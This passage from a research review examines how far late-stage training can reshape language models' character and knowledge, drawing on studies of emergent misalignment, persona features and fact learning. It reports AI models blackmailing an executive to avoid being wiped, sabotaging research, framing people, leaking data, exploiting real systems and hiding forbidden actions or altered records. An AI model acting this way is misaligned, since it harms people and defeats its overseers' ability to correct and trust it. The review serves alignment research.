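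Nadaf then removed those directions from the model's activity throughout harmful fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, whereas removing an equal number of random directions had no effect. Adding the directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects also increased broad misalignment by more than Nadaf's controls could explain. This fits the idea that the model treats training data as evidence about a character, since bad advice on four subjects is stronger evidence of general malice than bad advice on one.

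However, removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the experiment did not separate the broad effect from the learning that caused it. When Betley and colleagues presented the insecure code as teaching material, most of the broad misalignment disappeared, as the theory predicts. Nadaf's result goes against the theory. Models trained on the teaching version gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for the ordinary version.

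Developers use the same idea in a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt explicitly asks for the bad behaviour. The remedy may work less well than it seems. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes work by Dubiński and colleagues, who found that a model trained this way can appear aligned on general tests but still be misaligned on prompts that resemble its training data.

### Human-like behaviour and stock villains

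Marks and colleagues also point to things the Assistant says that nobody would have trained it to say. Claude Sonnet 4.5, explaining why humans crave sugar, wrote about "our ancestors" and "our biology". Another Claude model, running a small vending business, promised to deliver a customer's order in person and said it was wearing a blazer and tie. When the researchers started Claude Opus 4's answer with a line about hiding a secret goal, the model continued that the goal was making paperclips. Making paperclips is a stock example in stories about AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this answer.

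These cases are good evidence that pretraining text shapes how the Assistant talks, but much weaker evidence that a character governs what it does, since a system that merely reused common phrases would also write "our ancestors". In the paperclip case, the researchers had already supplied the premise that there was a secret, and the model only had to fill in what it was.

Some mistakes are not human-like, such as the claim that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 from a model that is good at mathematics. Marks and colleagues reply that a character can be wrong because its author is. A novelist who thinks water boils at 50°C will write a chemist who thinks so too. This is reasonable, but it means that neither human-like nor strange behaviour is strong evidence for or against the view on its own.

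### Characters inside the network

Evidence from inside models bears more directly on whether the characters come from pretraining. Much of it relies on sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into features that each ideally respond to one recognisable concept. Marks and colleagues report that autoencoders trained on a base model usually still work on its post-trained version, so post-training seems to keep most of the base model's concepts. In Claude Opus 4.5, one feature is active both when the model withholds information and in stories about people who conceal their thoughts. Wang and colleagues (2025) found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that can be used to strengthen or weaken emergent misalignment and also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters.

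Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Amplifying a single feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. Because the models' training data is undisclosed, they instead searched a million web documents for text that activated such features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on machine-written questions and answers based on the same content did.

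The persona selection model could explain the difference, because an answer in the Assistant's own voice is good evidence about the Assistant, unlike a story about a villain. But machine-written phrasing could also have caused the difference, and Vetter and colleagues did not separate the two explanations.

The best evidence on timing comes from Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*. They extracted persona vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour at 17 points in the pretraining of Olmo 3 7B. Each vector is the average difference in the model's activity between answers that show a trait and answers that show its opposite. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and adding these early vectors to the activity of the finished Instruct model still pushed its answers towards the trait. Results were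 broadly similar for a second model, Apertus-8B.

The early vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the vectors at the end of pretraining, where 1 means the same direction and unrelated directions would score close to 0. Traits also developed at different speeds. Evil reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. So some characters are represented long before plasticity could have declined much, but pretraining continues to refine those representations.

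Other work suggests that post-training mostly reorganises what a model learned in pretraining. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that simple classifiers can detect emotion in the activity of base models as accurately as in that of instruction-tuned ones. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links the default Assistant to a single direction in a model's activity. According to Marks and colleagues, the same direction exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional humans.

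None of this shows that post-training only selects a character learned in pretraining. Steering a model with a vector shows that the direction is enough to produce a trait, but the finished model may normally produce the trait another way. Marks and colleagues also warn that reused representations may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make reuse look more common than it is. Some features appear only after post-training. They made up less than 1% of the total in one study, but such features often concern refusals and responses to false information, which are central to safety training.

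### What late safety training can and cannot do

If the persona selection model is broadly right, safety training can make use of representations that pretraining has entrenched. Developers do not have to teach honesty separately for coding, medicine and law if they can shift the model toward a character who is honest in all three. A fairly small change late in training could then have wide effects, even in a model that learns new facts slowly.

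A small amount of bad training has just as large an effect, because the other characters remain available. *The Assistant Axis* describes the model's position near the Assistant end as "somewhat fragile", since some prompts and even ordinary conversations can move it away. Later training may shift the model toward a different character without erasing the first. This is another possible explanation for the rebound that Ji and colleagues observed, and it would also explain why Huang and colleagues could restore alignment faster than they had established it.

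Late training can produce a more limited range of characters. Anthropic's summary, *The persona selection model*, describes post-training as refining the Assistant roughly within the space of existing characters. Few humans or fictional robots are comfortable with being switched off, or work alongside thousands of copies of themselves. Marks and colleagues therefore recommend adding examples of characters who do to the training data, including fictional stories about well-behaved AIs.

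However, making a character available does not guarantee that post-training will select it. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* trained a model on Tice and colleagues' documents about misaligned AI during midtraining. The harmful effects tended to disappear after the model learned to reason in post-training. On more realistic tests, models trained on documents about aligned AI scored about the same as those trained on documents about misaligned AI.

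Fine-tuning may also damage the set of characters a model learned in pretraining. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, asked models to fill in a moral questionnaire while playing 100 different people. GPT-4o chose the most extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. Its answers when playing the same person also became less consistent. If harmful training makes the characters less distinct as well as selecting among them, later safety training will have a poorer set of characters to select from.

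The selected character is also not always consistent. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data. Models trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice nearly always picked a description of a misaligned AI as the one that resembled them. Models trained on insecure code or on bad security or legal advice always picked the aligned description. Yet the model trained on bad security advice gave at least one harmful answer in ten attempts to 97% of the test questions. The persona selection model is compatible with both patterns, because a malicious character might lie about itself, but it did not predict which data would produce which pattern.

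### Whether the Assistant explains everything

The main objection is that the Assistant may not be the only source of goals in the system. Marks and colleagues take this possibility seriously and describe a range of views. At one extreme, the network is an alien agent that plays the Assistant and could stop doing so. At the other, the network is like an operating system that runs a simulation, and only the simulated character has goals. In between, post-training might create a simple mechanism that switches between characters.

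They give an example of how such switching could deceive users. A model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer trains it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. If the model learns to switch to Bob whenever those Olympics come up, it misleads the user even though neither character is lying. Training the Assistant to be honest might not prevent this.

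One experiment shows that the Assistant's preferences can affect what the model writes as the user. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin to choose between a task the model prefers and a harmful one. In one version, the model continued the message with the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and with the other result 1% of the time. Its base model gave both results about equal probability. This rules out the idea that a post-trained model merely predicts text as the base model would, but it doesn't show whether the network has acquired goals of its own or the Assistant's traits have spread to other characters it writes.

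Long reinforcement learning makes the objection more pressing. Networks that start from random weights can learn superhuman chess and Go through reinforcement learning without any human examples, so goal-directed behaviour does not require characters learned from text. Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect language models to be different. First, post-training may mostly draw out abilities the model already has, although they acknowledge that the evidence is mixed, since small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seem to have gained new abilities. Second, adapting an existing character is an easier way to fit the training data than building a new kind of agent. They compare this to evolution, which turned the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers.

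They accept that the first reason will probably weaken as post-training grows. The second could fail if developers train models for work that no human-like character could do, such as running hundreds of factories from raw sensor data. Part of their reply is that post-training grew substantially during 2025, and they did not find the persona selection model any worse at predicting behaviour. This is their impression rather than a measurement, and they consider it plausible that the persona selection model will become much less useful.

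Reinforcement learning might also reshape the Assistant without creating a second agent. A comment on the post quotes *AI 2027*, a scenario in which training for long tasks gradually distorts an honest assistant. Its concept of honesty shifts to allow convenient falsehoods, and habits such as gathering resources become goals in themselves. The system still has a single character, but one that no longer resembles anyone in the pretraining data. In that case, the limits that pretraining sets on late training would no longer hold, and there would no longer be the same reason to expect the Assistant's motives to be familiar.

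## The view that late training can reach deep if it uses the right data

A third view is that safety training is shallow because of the data it uses. If a developer only shows a model how to answer chat messages, without explaining why some answers are better, the model may well misbehave once it controls a company's email. On this view, better examples could have changed the same model far more, even that late in training. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic. In experiments published in 2026, its researchers used fairly small amounts of carefully made data to change how models acted in situations quite unlike the data.

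Several of these experiments train the same finished model on different datasets. When a model barely responds to one dataset but responds strongly to another, a loss of plasticity cannot explain the weak response. None of the experiments compares early and late checkpoints, though, so the same data might have worked even better earlier in pretraining.

### The pretraining-prior hypothesis

The work began with tests for agentic misalignment, in which a model acting on its own, with tools such as email, does something harmful to protect itself or its goals. In the best-known scenario, the model reads in company emails that it is about to be wiped and that the man in charge of wiping it is having an affair. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's summary of the research, reports that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in up to 96% of runs.

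Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) give the full report in *Teaching Claude Why*. They considered three explanations for such behaviour. The rewards in safety training might have accidentally encouraged it. Training for other purposes, such as coding, might have had bad side effects. Or safety training might have left a gap, and the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They think the gap is largely responsible, because nearly all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models was chat without tools. A model in the blackmail scenario would then treat its prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and do what an AI in such a story usually does. This tendency from pretraining is much the same as the alignment prior that Tice and colleagues measure in base models.

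Kutasov and colleagues tested the idea by changing the AI's name. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 several versions of a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, in which the AI was called either Claude or a random name. Sabotage was much more common under the other names, as if safety training had taught the model how Claude should behave without changing how it expected other AIs to behave. But the rate was still quite high under the name Claude, so playing a different character explains only part of the problem.

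The rest of their case is less conclusive. Better safety data and stories about good AIs both reduced the misbehaviour, but either might also have done so if faulty rewards had caused it. The stronger evidence is that misbehaviour fell during reinforcement learning, even in a model without special preparation. If the safety rewards had encouraged blackmail, it should have become more common. In a separate, scaled-down run of post-training on a smaller model, Anthropic found that the misalignment rate fell slightly and then levelled off early, as one would expect if the training missed the relevant situations.

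However, both runs concentrated on safety data and barely tested reinforcement learning on coding and other skills. They are good evidence against faulty safety rewards as the explanation, but they can't rule out side effects from training on those other skills.

### Demonstrations with and without reasons

Kutasov and colleagues first tried training on scenarios like those in the test. They had Claude write tens of thousands of honeypots, situations that give the model a strong goal and a tempting but unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a rival AI. They sampled the model's responses, kept about 10,000 in which it resisted, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. The average misalignment rate on three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%. Choosing the responses with the preference model instead, which scores answers during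 reinforcement learning, worked even less well.

The researchers then added a passage to the model's system prompt (the instructions that come before a conversation) while it wrote the responses. The most effective passage described an AI that opposes deception, speaks up against unjust rules and leaves final decisions to humans. They removed the passage before training, so the model learned to give the same kind of answer without being told to. This reduced the misalignment rate to about 3%.

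| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Honeypots, the model's ordinary good responses | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, responses written with the best extra passage | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same method with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Two of the published responses show the difference. The AI does the right thing in both, but it explains why in much detail only in the response written with the extra passage. In the response written without it, an AI that assesses damage to fishing boats faces a test that will decide whether it or a faster but careless rival handles all future repairs. It goes through its goals at length and then rejects sabotage in a sentence. In the response written with the passage, an AI could falsify records to escape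 an unfair performance measure. It lists its obligations, explains that changing the data would be falsification, and decides to object through proper channels.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model learns more from examples of good reasoning than from examples of good behaviour alone. Dataset size does not explain the difference, since they got similar results in a subset of the comparisons after cutting every dataset to 8,000 transcripts.

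Another difference between the datasets might explain why one had a weaker effect. The weaker one contained the model's own responses to unaltered prompts. If a developer trains a model on a large random sample of its own answers, the first updates cancel out on average, because the sample already matches the model's predictions. The model can then learn only from how the sample is filtered, and here the filter removed behaviour that was already in the minority on the tests. Responses written under extra instructions contain more that the model would not have produced without them. Training on equally unfamiliar responses that do the right thing without giving a reason could separate the two explanations.

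Rigidity is unlikely to explain either case. The same model, trained on about the same number of tokens, ended up at 15% with one set of responses and 3% with the other.

In a variation on the experiment, the researchers trained the model on well-behaved responses to prompts that included a passage about stopping at nothing to achieve one's goals. This lowered the misalignment rate further, presumably because the model learned to behave well under an instruction that usually makes it behave worse.

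### Advice for users with a dilemma

The most efficient dataset was what Kutasov and colleagues call the difficult advice dataset, which contained no honeypots. In these conversations, a user who could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight asks the model what to do. The model has no tools and nothing at stake. Three million tokens of these conversations reduced misalignment on the honeypot tests as much as 85 million tokens of honeypots did.

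In a conversation the researchers picked at random, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defences act on more of the network without human approval. Attacks have become too fast for the staff, but an automatic response once cut off 47,000 customers. The model declines to name a new limit because that decision belongs to people who know the grid. It suggests allowing immediate automatic action only where the effects are small and easy to reverse, and asks whether the approval process could be faster.

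To produce such conversations, the researchers had Claude draft a scenario based on part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. Claude then improved the user's message and wrote a reply under instructions to follow the constitution. Finally, it reread the whole conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and revised the reply to match that part more closely.

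The last step accounted for most of the improvement. Without it, the misalignment rate was 19%, only slightly below the original model's 22%. Skipping the step that improved the user's message raised the rate only to 2%, within the margin of error. So the choice of topic did very little by itself, and training on conversations about the same dilemmas with slightly worse replies would have seemed to prove that late training can't change a model.

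The dataset also has less than a thousandth as many tokens as the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3 Instruct. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that late data must have a weak effect because there is little of it.

Training on honeypots also failed to reduce misbehaviour on Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a much wider range of problems. The model trained on advice got the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of that assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic trained on honeypots, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on honeypots. A developer who trains on data close to the test may therefore lose a warning sign without fixing the underlying problem.

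A later experiment at Anthropic also needed very little data. The company asked Claude Sonnet 5 to correct an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in 60 hours. The best one used just over 2,000 examples and closed 65% of the gap between the early version's score and a perfect score on a set of safety benchmarks. The released Opus 4.8 closed 72%.

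In related experiments on smaller models, the best methods also worked on benchmarks that the AI researcher had not seen. But the company did not test whether the gains would last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

### Documents and stories about a well-behaved AI

If models misbehave because of stories in their pretraining data, developers could train them on better stories. Kutasov and colleagues did this with synthetic document fine-tuning, which is further training on machine-written text that resembles pretraining data. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of clearly fictional stories in which an AI acts in line with the constitution, and then on ordinary chat transcripts. The resulting model misbehaved significantly less on the honeypot tests than one trained only on the transcripts, even though the stories were not written to address blackmail or similar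 temptations.

They then built a much larger collection of blog posts, podcast transcripts, academic papers and other documents that discuss the constitution. For variety, they had Claude list about a hundred types of document, divide each into subtypes and write several documents for each subtype. Some of the documents were neutral or critical, as some real ones would be. The most effective documents either imitated pretraining text or discussed the constitution openly, as a student might write about a country's constitution.

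Training on a large collection that emphasised positive stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The rate was still falling at 350 million tokens, the largest amount tested. This result can't be compared directly with the 1% for the advice dataset, because that figure is an average over three tests and the training started from a model that had already had safety training.

About 12,000 of the stories showed an AI with good mental health. Their narrators described how the AI set boundaries, handled self-criticism or stayed calm in a hard conversation. Adding these stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues do not know whether the psychological content matters or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would work as well.

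The format of the data mattered too. The researchers turned each set of documents into chats in which a user asks a question and the model answers with the document's content. Models trained on the documents remembered the constitution better and made up less about it than models trained on the chats, though the difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values. The researchers suggest that models already tend to learn facts from documents, whereas chat mostly teaches them how to use facts. Training on chat alone might also teach a model that the Assistant tends to invent things about this subject.

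A model could learn to recite a constitution without acting on it. Kutasov and colleagues report that models with better recall also did better on the open-ended questions and the blackmail test, which they take as a sign that the models had partly internalised the content. But the models also trained on different numbers of documents. More documents could have improved all three scores separately, so the correlation is weak evidence that knowing the constitution causes better behaviour.

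They also found a gap between what a model says Claude thinks and what it says when asked for its own view. The gap remained after fine-tuning on conversations that followed the constitution, and it was present even in Claude Opus 4.5. These models had evidently learned some things about a character called Claude that they still did not fully apply to themselves.

### Persistence through reinforcement learning

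Document training comes before the rest of post-training, which could undo it. To test whether it does, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model. One received only ordinary fine-tuning, mostly on harmless tasks such as mathematics and coding. The other three first trained on constitution documents. One of these then received the same ordinary fine-tuning, another trained on high-quality examples of harmless behaviour, and the third trained on conversations about its own values and beliefs. All four then went through reinforcement learning on tasks that reward harmless behaviour.

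Anthropic reports that the versions that were better aligned at the start of the run stayed ahead throughout, both in avoiding misconduct and in behaving admirably. The effect of the documents therefore persisted even as the model changed after document training.

This was a mild test, however, because the reinforcement learning pushed the model in the same direction as the documents. Training for success at coding or research might push it in a different direction, especially if the model can earn rewards by cheating. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would prevent this. OpenAI found that the effects of documents about misaligned AI tended to disappear once a model had learned to reason, which is another reason not to assume that the effects of these methods would last.

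Broader training data also helped within reinforcement learning. The researchers added tool descriptions and more varied and complex system prompts to a set of tasks in which a user makes a harmful request. The requests stayed the same, and the tools didn't help answer them. A model trained on a mixture of the original and altered tasks improved faster on the honeypot tests, by a small but significant margin. This is the result one would expect if Claude 4 misbehaved partly because its safety training had never included tools.

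### Model spec midtraining

A related method also uses documents, but to influence what a model learns from later demonstrations. A set of examples usually fits more than one principle, so a model that sees only the examples may learn the wrong one. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Model Spec Midtraining* by training the model between pretraining and fine-tuning on synthetic documents about its model spec, a written description of how it should behave and why.

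Li and colleagues illustrated the idea with fine-tuning data that expressed cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. A model could prefer cream cheese because it is cheap, because it is American, or for no further reason. They wrote one spec that based the preferences on affordability and another that based them on attachment to America. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese data.

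The copies learned different values. One preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies that had read the documents but had not been fine-tuned on cheese showed their values less strongly, so both the documents and the fine-tuning contributed.

This fits the idea, from the persona selection model, that training examples act as evidence about a character. Suppose that a thrifty character and a patriotic one are equally likely to choose cream cheese. Then

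new odds of thrifty over patriotic = old odds × 1.

The cheese data cannot distinguish the two characters, however many examples there are. The data rule out characters who would have chosen Brie, but if the documents have already made the thrifty character nine times as likely as the other, it stays nine times as likely. A developer could therefore change what late training achieves by changing the documents, without changing the fine-tuning data.

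Li and colleagues then applied the method to agentic misalignment. In their tests, a model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced, and it could prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. The fine-tuning data were single chat exchanges. As a baseline, they fine-tuned models on exchanges that included written reasoning about the spec, without any training on documents.

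| Model | Before this training | Fine-tuning with reasoning only | Documents, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The documents mattered far more for Qwen2.5-32B than for Qwen3-32B. Without the documents, fine-tuning with reasoning removed less than a third of the misbehaviour in Qwen2.5-32B but almost three-quarters of it in Qwen3-32B. On both models, documents followed by fine-tuning without written reasoning reduced misbehaviour more than fine-tuning with reasoning alone. This could be useful to developers who want to avoid training a model's reasoning directly because they rely on that reasoning to notice when something is wrong.

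Li and colleagues also varied the amount of fine-tuning data from 1,250 to 80,000 examples, keeping the documents at 41 million tokens. Models trained on the documents did better at every fine-tuning set size. On Qwen2.5-32B, they matched the other models with about 40 times less fine-tuning data. On Qwen3-32B, they needed about 60 times less without written reasoning and 10 times less with it. These figures count only the fine-tuning data, not the documents.

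The advantage on Qwen3-32B disappeared when the data was plentiful and included reasoning, because both methods brought misalignment close to zero. Either a large amount of good fine-tuning data can replace the documents, or the test had become too easy to show a difference. The comparison used only one training run at each size, so the exact savings are uncertain.

### Changed values or better coverage

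A model may do well in a new situation because its values have changed, or because its training covered a similar choice in another setting. The difference matters most in situations that nobody thought to cover.

Some of the training data resembled the tests more than its format suggests. To make the difficult advice dataset, Kutasov and colleagues first gave Claude a summary of the behaviour that worried them, a willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests. Claude then picked out the relevant principles in the constitution. The model spec that Li and colleagues used against agentic misalignment was about self-preservation and protecting one's goals, and it used Buddhist ideas of impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced. The tests measured whether a model would accept being replaced. Generalising from chat to tool use is a real achievement, but in both cases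 the training had already covered the moral question in the test.

A comparison by Li and colleagues tests more directly how much coverage matters. They wrote three specs with the same five core rules. The first stated only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third, about as long as the second, split them into many more detailed rules. Both longer specs reduced misalignment compared with the first, so wider coverage helped even without explanations.

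Explanations were better at preventing one kind of failure, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify doing harm. This failure occurred in 20% of cases for Qwen2.5-32B with the plain rules, 12% with the detailed rules and 2% with the explanations. The figures for Qwen3-32B were 6%, 2% and 0%. A model that has learned the purpose of a rule is apparently less likely to reinterpret it in this way, which is some evidence that the training changed more than coverage.

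The constitution documents are better evidence of broad change, because the constitution does not directly mention the test scenarios. But the researchers compared many datasets and kept improving the ones that did well on the honeypots, so the honeypots are no longer a fully independent test, even if none of their scenarios appear in the data. The automated assessment is a better check because it covers a wider range of problems.

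Later Claude models are weaker evidence than their scores suggest. Anthropic reports that every model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the agentic misalignment test. But Haiku 4.5 was trained on similar honeypots, and the pretraining data of more recent models may have included descriptions of the test. The models in the experiments finished pretraining before Anthropic published the test.

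Broad effects also depended on details of the data. The 10,000 honeypot transcripts had little effect, as did the advice data in which Claude had not rewritten the replies. Kutasov and colleagues knew this only because they had tests for the behaviour, so a developer cannot assume that training will have broad effects on a value it has no good test for.

Behaviour outside the original tests gives further reason for caution. By May 2026, Anthropic had used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems had used cyber exploits against real people and systems and had tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic studies what happens inside models, describes a growing need to trace such behaviour to its causes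 and to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment.

Follow-up case studies on Anthropic's alignment blog looked for failures in a wide range of simulated workplaces. The failures included altering records, hiding a code change and mislabeling a transcript. The studies cover models from several developers, so they are not a test of Anthropic's training methods, but they show many kinds of misconduct that a perfect score on a blackmail test does not rule out.

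A model's written reasoning also doesn't show whether training has changed its values. After training on difficult advice, a model in the blackmail scenario wrote out five options, described blackmail as a betrayal of basic ethical principles, and wrote that its replacement was a legitimate decision by the company. That reasoning may have led it to act well, or the model may have learned to write such passages along with the right action. The problem is growing, since Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Researchers will increasingly have to look at a model's internal activity as well as its answers.

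## Can a model learn new facts late without losing old ones?

Facts are easier to study than dispositions, because a question about someone's birthplace has one right answer. Researchers can teach a model new facts late in training, count how many it learns, and check whether it still answers questions about old ones correctly. In most of these experiments, the model learns the new facts but loses some old ones, mainly those that resemble the new ones.

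### Known and unknown facts

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment of this kind on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model of the time. To find out what the base model already knew, the researchers first asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set, they recorded the model's top answer and 16 random samples. They then used these answers to sort the questions into four categories.

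| Category | Top answers | Random samples | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | always right | – | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | sometimes right | – | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | never right | sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | never right | never right | 36% |

They then fine-tuned the model on question sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown facts. It learned the Unknown facts much more slowly than the others. Accuracy on fresh test questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the Unknown ones. After 50 passes it had learned everything, and its test accuracy had fallen. A simple formula describes the pattern:

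accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U,

where K and U are the known and Unknown examples learned so far, as shares of the whole training set. If half the examples are Unknown, learning all of them should cost about 4.2 percentage points. Accuracy in that case actually fell from 43.0% to 38.8%.

These figures understate the damage to old knowledge because the test included many questions the model could never answer. After 50 passes through a training set of only Unknown facts, the model answered 55.8% of HighlyKnown questions correctly, compared with 98.4% after 50 passes through HighlyKnown facts.

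The experiment compared known and new facts in one finished model, so it does not show that the slow learning comes from declining plasticity. An early checkpoint might show the same gap, because answering a question about a known fact only requires the model to produce something it has already stored. Partial traces from pretraining also affect how fast a model learns. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) describes fine-tuning on the identifiers of medical terms, where the best predictor of fast learning was whether the base model already held the answer in a form it could not reliably produce. The model stopped acquiring such terms by the tenth pass but was still learning the others up to the twentieth.

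### Learning to guess

Gekhman and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning on unknown facts teaches a model to give answers it has no basis for. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested a similar idea with multiple-choice questions. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on data in which the answers to unfamiliar questions were always B or C. The less familiar a test question was, the closer the model came to splitting its answers evenly between B and C, whatever the right answer. In another test, with short written answers, they labelled the unfamiliar training questions "I don't know", and the model gave that reply more often to unfamiliar questions.

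Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, found a related effect with ordinary conversations. They split the training answers into single claims and checked which ones the base version of Qwen 3 4B could already recall. They then built three training sets with the same prompts and the same 302 refusals. The sets differed only in the share of known claims among those that depended on factual knowledge. After training, they asked each model for biographies of 500 people and checked them against Wikipedia.

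| Known claims in training answers | Claims supported by Wikipedia | Supported claims in total | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.8% | 2,679 | 214 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 4,268 | 13 |
| 0% | 39.1% | 3,680 | 4 |

The model trained only on known claims was more reliable, but much of that gain came from refusing to answer, so it also told the user less. In its training data, questions it lacked the facts to answer led mostly to refusals, so it could learn when to refuse. The other two models had also been trained on detailed answers based on claims they could not recall. This fits Kang and colleagues' account.

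That account explains what a model does with questions it could never answer, but it is less clear why the model would stop giving correct answers that it used to give reliably.

### How a small model learns facts

To track how a model acquires knowledge from the start of training, Zucchet and colleagues trained a 44-million-parameter transformer from scratch on biographies of 64,000 invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. They wrote 25 sentence templates for each attribute and held back five per person for testing, so a model that had only memorised sentences would fail the test.

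The model learned in three phases. It first quickly learned how common each birthplace or employer was, without linking any of them to a name. Its performance then plateaued, and the plateau lasted longer when the data included more people. The model began to connect people with their attributes only after the plateau.

During the plateau, the attention layers were learning to attend to the person's name earlier in the text. Zucchet and colleagues showed this by imposing a trained model's attention patterns on a new model. With patterns from after the plateau, the new model skipped the plateau. Until the attention layers attend to the name, the training signal is spread over irrelevant words and the feed-forward layers store facts slowly.

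As soon as the model had learned anything about individuals, it began to make confident false predictions about people absent from its training data. Fine-tuning on new people therefore starts from wrong predictions, which take many steps to correct. Old knowledge collapsed early, before the model had learned much about the new people, and the collapse was worse when there were more of them.

Further training on people who had appeared only rarely in pretraining did not have this effect. Accuracy on them rose from about 50% to nearly 70% without a sudden loss, so training late was not harmful in itself.

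### Where the damage happens

Fine-tuning seems to damage the feed-forward layers, rather than disturb the attention patterns and leave the old facts intact but out of reach. The evidence is that attention patterns stayed stable in Zucchet and colleagues' work, along with their results from a toy network without attention.

A larger model gave a similar result. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 facts it knew well and 8,000 it did not know. They tested it on other facts it had known well that were not in the fine-tuning data. In some runs they froze part of the network.

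| Layers trained | New facts learned | Old facts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All, without any unknown facts | – | 95.8% |

Changes to the feed-forward layers alone caused all of the usual damage. When only the attention layers were trained, the model learned the question format but hardly any new facts.

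*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless found that attention changes too. The study taught Qwen2.5-1.5B about invented people, then fine-tuned it on questions about other people it had never seen. As the model's recall of the known people fell, its attention to their names fell as well. A penalty that kept the attention layers' output close to the original reduced the loss of recall.

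Ending the training with known facts also helped. When these made up the last 20% of the data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Accuracy also improved on types of fact that the added examples did not cover, so the model had evidently kept some of the knowledge it seemed to have lost.

These results conflict with Zucchet and colleagues' less than they appear to. Dang and colleagues' baseline for attention was a model fine-tuned on known facts, and such fine-tuning itself strengthens attention to names. Part of the decline they report may therefore reflect an increase in the baseline rather than a drop in the model they compared with it.

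Attention layers may also damage stored facts even if their attention patterns stay stable. The patterns determine which tokens a layer draws information from, but separate weights determine what information it passes on, and Zucchet and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves these out. Late training can apparently damage stored facts even when it teaches no new ones. In the synthetic tests of *Stability Does Not Mirror Plasticity* (2026), a model that learned a new procedure by changing only the weights that determine what information is passed on kept about 19% of its stored facts, while a model that changed only the weights behind the attention patterns kept 54%.

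### Learning that becomes easier with time

In another experiment, more relevant to declining plasticity, Zucchet and colleagues divided the invented people into groups and trained the model on one group after another. New groups became easier to learn as training went on, probably because the attention patterns kept improving. A simple decline in plasticity would have made each group harder to learn than the last.

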